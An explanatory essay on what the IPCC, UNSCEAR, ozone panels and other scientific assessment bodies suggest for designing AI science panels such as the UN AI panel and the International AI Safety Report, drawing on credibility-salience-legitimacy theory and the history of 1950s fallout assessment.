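# What ozone, radiation, biodiversity and health assessment bodies show about designing AI science panels

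## What assessment bodies do, and the AI panels that now exist

A scientific assessment body is a group of experts that governments or an international organisation ask to gather the existing research on a problem and judge what it shows. Such bodies began assessing radioactive fallout in the 1950s and later took up ozone loss, climate change, cancer-causing substances and the decline of species. Since 2023 governments have launched two similar international efforts for artificial intelligence (AI), and some scholars and officials have argued that AI needs a panel like the one for climate change.

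It is hard to tell from the older bodies' rules alone how much AI panels can learn from them. A rule may have worked well for ozone scientists because of some fact about ozone, such as that anyone with the right instrument could measure it. The transfer test for each design feature is therefore to find out what condition made it work and whether AI meets that condition.

### What counts as an assessment

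A widely used definition comes from a research programme that compared environmental assessments, on subjects from climate change to water management, to learn why only some influenced policy. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and to make it public "in a form intended to be useful for decision making". By "formal" they mean that an outsider can easily tell who took part, what they produced and on whose authority. They deliberately keep "knowledge" broad, so that researchers can observe which kinds of expertise each body admits. They count companies, laboratories and campaign groups as decision makers, as well as ministries.

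An assessment differs from private advice because it is public. A chief scientist's memo to a minister may draw on the same studies, but nobody outside the ministry can check it. The distinction from original research is less sharp, because Clark and colleagues also count efforts that conduct new studies. Most of the bodies below conduct few or none. In the narrower sense that fits them, an assessment is an organised, public effort to gather and judge existing knowledge in a form meant to be useful for decisions. It also differs from regulation, because a regulator issues binding rules, whereas an assessment body can only produce findings that rule-makers may or may not read.

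Countries could rely on their own scientists, though Clark and colleagues observe that most see advantages in pooling expertise and data. But scholars of international relations have long doubted that the results would sway anyone, because governments tend to suspect each other of using science to gain an advantage. Much of the design of assessment bodies is meant to address that suspicion. Who picks the experts and who approves the text both affect whether a government will find the result sound, relevant to its choices and fairly made, which this literature calls credibility, salience and legitimacy. Six established bodies handle these matters quite differently.

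| Body | Founded | Who appoints the experts | Who approves the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals | 1989 | Treaty governments endorse the co-chairs, who recruit other experts, often from government nominees | The panels themselves | At least every four years; the technology panel yearly |
| UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) | 1955 | Each state on the committee designates a scientist | The committee | Yearly to the UN General Assembly; detailed studies every few years |
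| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1988 | Its Bureau of elected scientists, mostly from nominees | Member governments: the summary line by line, the chapters as a whole | Every five to seven years |
| Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) | 2012 | Its own expert panel, from nominees of governments and other organisations | Member governments, as in the IPCC | About three years for each assessment |
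| Expert committees of the World Health Organization (WHO) | 1948 | WHO's Director-General | The committee | Irregularly; some every year or two |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies causes of cancer | 1965; classifications from 1971 | IARC's staff | The experts at the meeting | Usually two or three volumes a year |

Governments control the final wording of the best-known summaries, from the IPCC and IPBES, but not the findings of the ozone panels, the WHO committees or IARC. UNSCEAR is an intermediate case because the experts who approve its reports represent their countries.

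### How the IPCC writes a report

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008), the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC to assess climate change based on the latest science. Its member governments meet in plenary sessions to set the body's rules and approve some of its texts. They also elect the Bureau, a group of scientists who oversee the work between sessions.

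A report begins with scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate experts, and those the Bureau selects draft an outline. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the plenary then decides whether the work should continue and agrees the scope, schedule and budget. The outline contains little more than chapter titles and indicative bullet points, but De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, finds that it sets the report's overall narrative, and that governments use the plenary session to put forward questions and dispute terminology before anyone has drafted a chapter.

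The same three groups then draw up lists of possible authors, and the Bureau chooses from these lists but can also add people known through their publications. Scientists who are not selected are invited to register as reviewers. The hundreds of authors volunteer their time and may not make recommendations. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written* describes the required tone as relevant to policy but neutral about it.

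The authors' drafts then go through two rounds of review. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2011) revised at a session in Kampala, experts comment on the first draft, and governments and experts together comment on the second. Authors must reply in writing to every comment, and an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on review commits the organisation to publishing those replies. A reader who suspects that the authors brushed aside an objection can therefore look up what they answered. (The Synthesis Report, which draws the volumes together, gets a single combined round.)

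In the last step, delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors present to defend the science, and must agree on each sentence. The long chapters behind it are only "accepted" without line-by-line discussion, which the IPCC's (2024) fact sheet on approval says signifies that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. After acceptance, authors may change a chapter only to correct grammar and similar errors or to keep it consistent with the summary. Wording that governments negotiated in the summary can therefore end up in the chapters, but the IPCC openly lists such changes in writing.

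Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown a sentence it has agreed to, but it also raises the suspicion of political editing. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critique by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University (2026), calls it the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The process is also slow, and Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the politics of climate change have made approval steadily harder to reach.

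### The UN AI panel

The newer of the two AI bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI panel. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, meaning ties, usually financial, that could bias their judgement or reasonably appear to.

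The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It is due to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter thematic briefs whenever its members think them necessary. The General Assembly limited the panel's work to the non-military domain, which excludes the use of AI in weapons. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and civil society that the same resolution set up.

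More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The Secretary-General recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

States chose the members, but they do not approve the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the resolution contains no approval step. This partly answers Tucker and colleagues, who found it unclear whether governments would filter the panel's output as they do the IPCC's summaries. Governments still have influence in other ways. They set the deadline for the report and help to pay for the work. The General Assembly provided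 no new budget and invited voluntary contributions, and Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, supported the first report. Although the panel describes itself as a standing body, the General Assembly left its continuation open pending a review due in 2027.

The panel also has no plenary of governments to write its rules. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel, which richer countries firmly opposed. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore work out the procedures, including how to select evidence and review drafts, while reports are already coming due.

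The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. It produced the report in the three months after its first meeting, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The members took responsibility for the content and described it as a "broad consensus" in which nobody had to endorse every point. UN staff helped with editing and drafting but answered to the panel on substance. The panel followed the report with briefs in the autumn, announcing the first in September under the heading *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). By November it had also published one on how countries can build AI capacity, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. The next annual report is due at the second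 Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The International AI Safety Report

The other effort is older and has a narrower subject. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and only the risks that arise at the frontier of what such systems can do. Partly to complement the UN AI panel, it leaves out topics such as bias and copyright, which the first edition covered.

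Governments have a formal place in the process, but only as advisers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback. The writing team of more than 30 people "jointly had full discretion" over the content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and, like the IPCC, makes no policy recommendations. For the first editions, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* let the Chair decide the scope, the membership of the writing group and the final wording. The IPCC gives no one comparable authority. Concentrating authority in the Chair makes the process faster and ties the report's standing closely to the Chair's.

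Outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry list for 2026 includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build the systems under assessment. The writers consider these comments and adopt them "where appropriate". The IPCC is stricter and requires a written reply to each comment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, the research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

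The two AI efforts overlap in subject and in people. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and at least two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN AI panel. Agreement between the two efforts is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate sets of experts would be.

### Speed, and who owns the evidence

An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, by Oweke's count. The UN AI panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held, the length would double between ten and eighteen times during the six years spent preparing an IPCC-style report, and roughly two or three times even between yearly reports.

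Both AI bodies say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Assessors face a similar dilemma, because review takes time. The UN AI panel called its three-month report a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so much of the scrutiny comes after publication, whereas the IPCC's comes before. The thematic briefs are quicker still and, according to Oweke, get less scrutiny than the annual reports.

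The other difficulty is company-held evidence, meaning data, studies or expertise that only firms with a stake in the result possess. Climate scientists can measure a glacier or the carbon dioxide in the air without asking an oil company, but outsiders cannot test an AI model that its developer has not released. The UN AI panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, so the models of greatest interest to an assessor may be the ones that the fewest people can examine. Even for released models, much of the evidence comes from the firms. For example, Bengio and colleagues draw on security analyses by AI companies when they report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

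Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN AI panel of inconsistency. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but these critics argue that its claims about capabilities, including its estimate of doubling times, rely heavily on evidence from developers or sources close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. The request is reasonable, but a better method of weighing evidence would not supply the missing evidence. The General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise existing research and gave it no power to demand data from anyone. Some of the relevant knowledge does reach the panel through its members. By Oweke's count, four of them have their main jobs at large American technology firms, which creates a conflict of interest.

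Companies' ownership of data is a bigger problem in AI because the field changes so quickly. In a slow-moving field, assessors can wait for company data to come out through journals, lawsuits or leaks, and the data will still describe what they are assessing. An AI panel that waited for public and independently reproduced evidence would often end up assessing a model that its developer had already replaced.

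## Credibility, salience and legitimacy

AI panels have to trade speed against how well they check evidence. Researchers found such conflicts so often in environmental assessments that they built a theory around them. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue that scientific information is unlikely to influence decisions unless its intended users find it salient, credible and legitimate.

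### Three judgements by an audience

Salience is how relevant information is to the choices someone faces. It depends on timing and scale as well as subject matter. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rains will come, not only how much rain will fall. Credibility is whether someone perceives the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is whether they perceive the process that produced it as unbiased and fair, including whether it considered their values and concerns.

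Cash and colleagues treat credibility, salience and legitimacy as judgements that each audience makes by its own standards, so the same report can be credible to one government and not to another. They give the example of the aquifer under the American Great Plains, which farmers have been pumping faster than is sustainable. State officials may trust the state geological survey because it employs good geologists and its work has passed peer review, while landowners may distrust it because its geologists do not know the local conditions. Judgements can differ just as widely between countries. Frank Biermann's case study, in the collection by Clark and colleagues, examined why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in richer countries.

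Most audiences cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by who took part, whether interested parties could have steered the result, and whether the organisation has been right before. They are also more willing to trust a source that others already trust. A poor report may therefore convince them when a careful one does not. The theory is about which information people use, so a panel that was credible, salient and legitimate could still be wrong.

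Cash and colleagues explain why each attribute matters by starting with one scientist and one decision maker, then adding people. Salience is a problem even with only these two, because the scientist may pick a question that is interesting and tractable but has no bearing on the decision. The only remedy is for them to talk.

If a second scientist gives conflicting advice on the same question, relevance no longer helps the decision maker choose between them. She will probably listen to whichever scientist she finds more believable, so credibility becomes decisive. When there are several decision makers with different interests, they will also care who set the research agenda, whose concerns it covered and which policy options the experts considered. Any of them who thinks the process was unfair may reject a finding even if it is relevant and plausible. Legitimacy therefore matters most for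 bodies that answer to many decision makers, such as the UN AI panel, which reports to 193 member states.

### Thresholds and trade-offs

The theory's central claim is that each attribute has a threshold. If an audience rates a report below the threshold on one attribute, high ratings on the other two do not make up for it. Clark and colleagues add that passing all three thresholds does not guarantee influence. A government may ignore a report it finds relevant, sound and fair because it has already committed itself to a policy, or because it expects other governments to respond only to power.

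Nobody has worked out where the thresholds lie. Cash and colleagues say only that they exist, differ between issues and shift over time. In the United States, for example, the organisers of a national climate change assessment first brought together regional groups to help choose the questions, which served salience and legitimacy, and later handed the analysis to a narrower set of experts to secure credibility. A follow-up paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), claims more cautiously that efforts to apply science are more likely to be effective when they raise all three attributes together, which is easier to defend but also harder to refute.

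The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador shows what happens when an assessment lacks legitimacy. Before the stock collapsed, scientists estimated its size partly from the catch rates of the offshore fleet, which claimed that the stock was healthy. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer fish, but the scientists had no method for including their observations. The inshore fishermen doubted the estimates, and Cash and colleagues interpret their main complaint as one about fairness, since the process counted only the offshore fleet's observations. That complaint is hard to separate from their doubts about the estimates, because leaving out the inshore catches was unfair to those fishermen and also discarded a warning about the stock.

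Organisers who try to increase credibility, salience or legitimacy often reduce one of the other two. Scientists at an international maize and wheat centre in Mexico had long kept farmers out of their breeding programmes, because involving them would have made it impossible to standardise the trials. The research kept its credibility, but the crops often lacked the taste or storage life that farmers wanted, and farmers had no reason to regard the process as theirs. The centre then began to test ways to breed crops jointly with farmers. In 2002, Cash and colleagues wrote that it was too early to say whether this worked.

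Cash and Clark (2001) report in *From Science to Policy* that the IPCC protected its credibility by accepting as authors only experts with relevant peer-reviewed publications. For a time, this rule kept it from recruiting practitioners who knew how to assess local climate impacts but did not publish.

A report that goes beyond physical causes to economic effects and policy options is more useful to ministers. But Cash and Clark point out that it also has to rely on more disputed kinds of knowledge, and that governments find it much harder to agree on which future emissions or policies to study than on how emissions change the atmosphere. The UN AI panel has a broader remit than the International AI Safety Report, so it can expect more arguments over what it chooses to examine.

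### The Global Biodiversity Assessment

The standard example of credibility without salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched in Jakarta in November 1995. UNEP (1995) called it the most comprehensive analysis of the science of biological diversity ever attempted. Over 1,500 scientists and other experts produced its 1,140 pages. The organisers had it peer reviewed and kept it independent of the politics of the governments it was written for, the parties to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

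Reviewers generally praised the report, but one of the participating scientists said it "sank like a lead balloon". According to Cash and Clark, the governments largely ignored it and did not use it as a source book for domestic conservation.

Part of the explanation is what the governments were arguing about. Raustiala and Victor (1996), in *Biodiversity Since Rio*, recount that industrialised countries wanted the treaty to promote conservation, while developing countries also wanted money, technology and a share of the profits from their genetic resources. The two sides also fought over who would control the treaty's fund. In 1995, the year of the assessment, they agreed to start work on binding rules for the safety of genetically modified organisms, although an earlier UNEP study had found almost no connection between biotechnology and biodiversity loss. A long survey of species distribution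 and ecosystem change was of little use to delegates in these disputes.

The governments had not asked for the survey, either. According to the chronology in the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society*, the steering group first met in May 1993, some months before the treaty came into force. Cash and Clark date the start later, between the first and second meetings of the treaty's members. A critic complained that scientists "just decided we needed this and did it". By contrast, the 1985 ozone assessment appeared when the main parties to the coming negotiations wanted an authoritative account of the science.

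The usual label for this example is too simple, because the assessment also failed on legitimacy. Cash and Clark report that some countries, particularly developing ones, viewed it with hostility, and that some treaty members refused to accept any outside scientific assessment. They also qualify its credibility, calling it state of the art "by western standards". The case is good evidence that expert authorship and peer review are not enough, but it does not show that better-chosen questions would have made the report succeed.

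Four international conventions requested and authorised the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, published in 2005, according to *The future of Global Environmental Assessments* by Bennett, Reid and colleagues. The organisers wrote a separate summary for each convention and a fifth for businesses. They also started 34 regional and local assessments because the effects of damage to ecosystems vary so much from place to place.

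### Why the process matters more than the report

Much of this theory came out of the Global Environmental Assessment project, a Harvard-based programme that brought together researchers from several disciplines for about five years. Clark and colleagues, who helped to lead it, say they at first expected a report's influence to depend mostly on its content and on the links between its writers and users. They were especially interested in how institutions make reports credible.

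When they reviewed their cases halfway through, they concluded that the report was the wrong thing to study in almost all of them. Influence seemed to depend on the long exchange around the report, in which scientists, officials and other interested groups gathered data, argued and learned from each other. Cash and Clark illustrate this with a thought experiment in which officials react differently to the same findings depending on whether they come from the IPCC, the US Department of Energy or Greenpeace.

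In the aquifer study, a local water district in southwest Nebraska and a county adviser who linked farmers with the state university began bringing the various sides together in the 1970s. Farmers and water managers said what they wanted to know, such as how a limit on pumping would affect the aquifer, or what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists contributed their modelling skills and had their work peer-reviewed, and the district's technicians collected readings from local wells. The farmers got answers to their questions without taking over the modelling.

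Several water districts in Texas lacked these connections. By the late 1990s their managers saw that they needed to restrict pumping, but they had no information that would convince local people. The comparison is useful because the districts faced similar problems over the same aquifer, though it cannot rule out other differences between them.

The same caution applies to the whole project. Clark and colleagues state that they wanted to explore propositions, not test hypotheses, and chose their cases accordingly. After the midterm review, the researchers returned to cases they had already studied to look for salience, credibility and legitimacy, and added new cases on local decisions. They therefore used the same material to develop the theory and to illustrate it. They also knew the outcome of each case, which makes it easy to conclude that any ignored report must have lacked salience.

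Some of the cases suggest a different explanation. Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political context changed, rather than the assessments themselves. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the 2003 paper drew on more than 30 case studies, which makes it less likely that the link between influence and credibility, salience and legitimacy is a coincidence. A proper test would still have to rate assessments on all three attributes before anyone knew whether governments would use them.

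### Objections to the theory

Heink and colleagues argued in 2015 that the terms credibility, salience and legitimacy are ambiguous. Uses of "credibility" show this. Cash and colleagues treat it as something an audience perceives. In *From regional climate models to usable information*, information is credible if it meets norms that scientists widely accept, even if no minister believes it. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* replaces the word with "quality". Two researchers could therefore agree that a panel is credible after measuring different things, one by examining its methods and the other by surveying its readers.

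Credibility and legitimacy also overlap, because audiences judge both partly by who took part. If a panel adds experts from a neglected region and its influence grows, it may be impossible to tell which of the two improved. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure them separately, but it matters less to someone designing a panel, who can still identify which audience needs convincing and of what.

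Dunn and Laing (2017) challenged the theory more directly in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*. They interviewed more than seventy policymakers about urban water and concluded that the theory reflects what scientists care about. The policymakers wanted research that was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible, and gave much lower priority to credibility and legitimacy.

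Tangney (2017) replied in *What use is CRELE?* that interviews of this kind should not alone determine a framework's worth, and that the proposed replacement would bring its own dangers. One such danger is easy to imagine, since a lobbyist's briefing can be timely, accessible and simple to apply. Tangney accepted that the original theory is flawed but thought it "does at least point to appropriate priorities" for public decisions.

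The interviews may also conflict with the theory less than they appear to. Cash and colleagues already count timeliness as part of salience, and Dunn and Laing acknowledge that their list counts relevance twice. People also tend not to mention what they take for granted. A water manager who gets research only from sources she already trusts has little reason to mention credibility, and if the threshold claim is right, she would notice it mainly when it was missing. The findings do show that relevance and timing deserve more effort than scientists usually give them. But the findings are a weaker guide to international panels, where governments have more reason to suspect each other's experts.

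Research on health policy supports the original theory. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* examines how the World Health Organization developed its policies on two ways of giving children preventive malaria drugs. It found that technically good evidence did not secure universal agreement, even inside this highly technical organisation. The experts also cared whether the evidence answered the policy question and whether the process for considering it was legitimate.

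Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, re-examine the theory in light of digital technology, demands for equity and a "post-truth world". They conclude that it still seems useful, but describe their explorations as tentative. This is modest support, because Cash is one of the theory's main authors.

Bennett and colleagues raise what may be the most practical objection, which is the work involved in following the theory's advice. They find that over the 20 years since the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, organisers kept adding steps to make assessments more salient, credible and legitimate, bringing in more disciplines, more regions, Indigenous knowledge and analysis of policy options. Each addition had a good reason, but together they made assessments slower and more burdensome. Jabbour and Flachsland (2017), in *40 years of global environmental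 assessments*, likewise found that assessments had become much more complex while the teams managing them had not grown to match. Bennett and colleagues report from the same research that the number of objectives and questions rose while the number of authors hardly changed.

Government approval gives a text legitimacy, but Bennett and colleagues warn that it can also produce vague wording that no country finds threatening. Assessments by private groups can be quicker and bolder, though some groups have less expertise and less claim to represent anyone. The review therefore recommends a variety of assessments with different purposes instead of one meant to satisfy everybody. For AI, this supports having both a broad UN panel and a narrower safety report, provided that they do not overburden the same small group of experts.

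### Stating the transfer test

The three attributes make the transfer test more precise. For any feature of an older assessment body, the test is to establish which audience came to see the work as more salient, credible or legitimate because of that feature, what condition made that possible, and whether AI meets that condition.

A formal request from the intended users helps make an assessment salient, but only if they still face the same question when the answer arrives. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had no such request, while the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had four. The Millennium assessment took about four years, and when it ended, ecosystems were still declining for much the same reasons. Governments have requested both of the AI efforts, but whether the answers will still be relevant when they arrive depends on the question. How governments should organise the testing of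 AI systems may stay open for years, while a question about what the best systems can do may need a new answer within months.

The Nebraska arrangement is harder to transfer. It worked partly because the people who wanted answers could contribute their own data, which the water district's technicians could collect by reading the wells. Most governments have no comparable access to an AI model that its developer has not released. To copy the arrangement, an AI panel would have to bring in the companies that do have access, which would give other audiences reason to doubt that the process was fair.

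## Neutrality between rival states: UNSCEAR and radioactive fallout

In the 1950s, the governments with the most data on radioactive fallout, the debris that nuclear explosions spread through the atmosphere, were also the ones testing nuclear weapons. Other countries had little reason to take their word that the tests were safe. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union nevertheless joined a UN committee, UNSCEAR, to assess the harm. The committee had a mandate to collect and evaluate scientific reports but not to recommend what to do about them.

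### What neutrality means here

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is neutral in the sense that its mandate is to report levels and effects without recommending policy. GreenFacts quotes the committee's description of its task as "to assess and report levels and effects of exposure to ionizing radiation", meaning radiation strong enough to damage living cells.

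A committee with a neutral mandate can still reach biased conclusions or depend on governments. Its experts may never mention policy, yet choose assumptions that make a danger look small. Edwards and Goh, in *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on, or related to, human health*, distinguish a panel's scientific independence from its structural independence, and find that only one of the six panels they compare is structurally autonomous. UNSCEAR, which is not one of the six, has little structural independence despite its neutral mandate, because states choose its scientists.

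### Why the nuclear powers agreed to it

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi describes in *Political Fallout* how Japanese authorities began checking tuna for radioactivity to reassure consumers, but found more contaminated fish and set off a nationwide panic. Geneticists in the United States and the Soviet Union warned that radiation could cause inherited damage, but they had no institution where they could settle their disagreements.

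In its newsletter, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1955) called for a UN commission to study contamination from bomb tests and set an agreed danger threshold. According to Higuchi, the scientists' movement wanted such a study to support international regulation of the tests.

The American government adopted a version of the idea that suited it better. Takahashi traces this version to Merril Eisenbud, who ran fallout research at the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that developed the bombs. Eisenbud backed a suggestion from a former colleague, and it reached the UN through the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and the US ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge. Higuchi argues that the United States and Britain sponsored a "purely technical body" to keep the question of fallout separate from that of a test ban.

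The minutes of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) support this. The British delegate called military questions "quite out of place" and promised to vote against amendments that would bring them in. The Soviet delegate wanted the Assembly to respond to public demands for an end to nuclear tests. India did not ask for the tests to stop, but it objected to the proposed membership, warning against an "oligarchy" in atomic energy. The sponsors wanted scientists from 11 countries, four of them English-speaking and only one Latin American.

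After pressure from the Latin American delegations, the number of member states rose to 15: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the committee, *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), without a vote on 3 December.

The Soviet Union had lost the argument over the committee's mandate, but Higuchi finds that Soviet physicists and geneticists on the committee still helped their government's campaign for a test ban. They also used the fallout issue at home against Lysenkoism, the officially favoured doctrine that rejected modern genetics.

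There is therefore good evidence that the Western sponsors hoped to put off demands for a ban, but this does not show that the committee did what they hoped. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, describes attempts to control the committee's scientific debate and public image. He also finds that its scientists formed an international network that aspired to objectivity and political independence.

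### Pooling the measurements

The committee first met in March 1956, behind closed doors. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Briefing Note re Status Report Item 24.b* (1956), an internal American memo, shows that US diplomats planned no publicity and expected "political maneuvering" over weapons tests and Communist China.

The committee's scientists could bring alternates and consultants, and their governments submitted national measurements. Much of the equipment had military origins. Herran notes that the superpowers built their first radioactivity monitoring networks in the late 1940s for surveillance, because fallout revealed a rival's nuclear tests.

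Measurements from different countries are hard to combine unless laboratories collect samples and count radioactivity in the same way. This mattered most for strontium-90, a long-lived product of nuclear explosions that passes from soil into milk and grain and lodges in bone. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 894th Meeting* (1957), the United States supplied standard samples of strontium-90 so that other countries could check their instruments, and UNSCEAR helped to start a worldwide programme for sampling fallout. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958), the American delegate reported that his country had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries and had analysed some 25,000 samples. About a fifth of the papers UNSCEAR received were American.

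India's delegate was less satisfied. A few countries had supplied most of the data, and their figures for strontium-90 disagreed in the densely populated northern latitudes where most of it fell. The committee also had no data from "a large part of the world". In 1955, India had objected to a clause that excluded the People's Republic of China by limiting contributions to members of the UN and its agencies.

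Higuchi writes that the United States and Britain used their superior research resources to steer the committee towards a reassuring conclusion, but lost control as Japanese and Soviet scientists challenged them. Japanese researchers, for example, discovered highly contaminated rice. By May 1958, according to a secret cable from Lodge at the US mission to the UN, the committee's draft included the finding that people who ate mainly rice might receive five times the bone marrow dose of people who drank milk. American scientists had supplied more data than anyone else, but they could not keep out findings from a country that made its own measurements.

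### Is any dose safe?

The hardest scientific problem was whether small doses do any harm. The committee explains in a later *Report to the General Assembly* that most organs can lose many cells without ill effect, so the damage from killing cells appears only above a threshold dose. But radiation can also alter a cell without killing it, and an altered cell may eventually lead to cancer or, in the reproductive organs, to hereditary disease. If this second kind of harm has no threshold, even a tiny dose will injure some people when the whole world's population receives it.

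The committee acknowledged that it did not know whether there is a threshold dose below which radiation does no harm. A United Nations working paper sets out the calculation twice, once assuming that harm rises in proportion to dose from zero and once assuming a threshold. The choice matters because if the threshold for leukaemia is above the doses that fallout delivers, fallout causes no leukaemia.

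According to Lodge's cable summarising the draft of the 1958 report, even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm, and perhaps harm to the exposed person as well. On the most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing could cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia, 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects a year. This hazard was still only a fraction of that from medical and natural sources.

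These ranges were so wide that governments could draw opposite lessons from the same report. In the General Assembly debate that December, the Soviet delegate used the report's findings to warn of 3,750,000 serious cases within a generation. The American delegate stressed the "wide margins of uncertainty" and noted that the doses closely matched those published by the US National Academy of Sciences. Sweden's delegate added that new studies had cast doubt on whether very small doses cause genetic damage in proportion to their size. All three wanted the committee to continue.

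In its 1962 report, the committee said it was prudent to assume that any dose of radiation, however small, might cause some genetic damage.

### The dispute over ending the tests

UNSCEAR had no power to recommend policy, but saying that every dose of radiation may do harm would come very close to recommending fewer nuclear explosions, because fewer explosions would mean less harm. The argument over how close the committee could go centred on paragraph 54 of the last chapter of its 1958 report.

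Soviet scientists wanted the paragraph to call for an end to the tests. The Belgian delegation drafted a compromise that listed ending contamination from nuclear explosions as one of several steps that would benefit human health. Lodge reported that the State Department thought this was the best wording it could get. The majority adopted the compromise, and the committee printed the Soviet text in a footnote. Sweden's delegate explained afterwards that members had disagreed about what their mandate allowed, not about the science.

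The compromise worked because it was a statement about health, which the committee had a mandate to make, and governments could still argue that national security mattered more. But Lodge warned that people inside and outside the UN would read it as a call to suspend testing. The distinction between a health statement and a call to stop testing weakened further in 1962, after both superpowers had resumed testing, when the committee wrote that a final end to nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations.

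### What it contributed to the 1963 treaty

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but not underground. The UN Information Service (2006) credits UNSCEAR's first two reports with laying "the scientific grounds" for the treaty, and UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) makes the same claim for the first report alone. Both sources come from the UN system, and neither passage shows that a negotiator changed position because of a report.

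The diplomatic record better supports a smaller claim. Lodge admitted that few of the facts were new, but expected the "UN imprint" to give them worldwide attention and authority. In an earlier cable from the US mission to the UN, he had argued that dismissing fallout as "negligible" had become counter-productive, and urged Washington to back the committee's science in full. He also advised the United States to announce any move towards suspending tests before the report came out. Later that year, delegates at the UN General Assembly cited the report as one reason for urgency.

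In late August 1958, about two weeks after the UN published the report, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year. The report may have influenced him, but so may a conference of Eastern and Western experts that had ended in Geneva the day before his offer. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts agreed that radioactive debris, sound waves, seismic waves and radio signals could reveal explosions. The US government therefore had new reason to think it could detect cheating, as well as new reason to worry about fallout.

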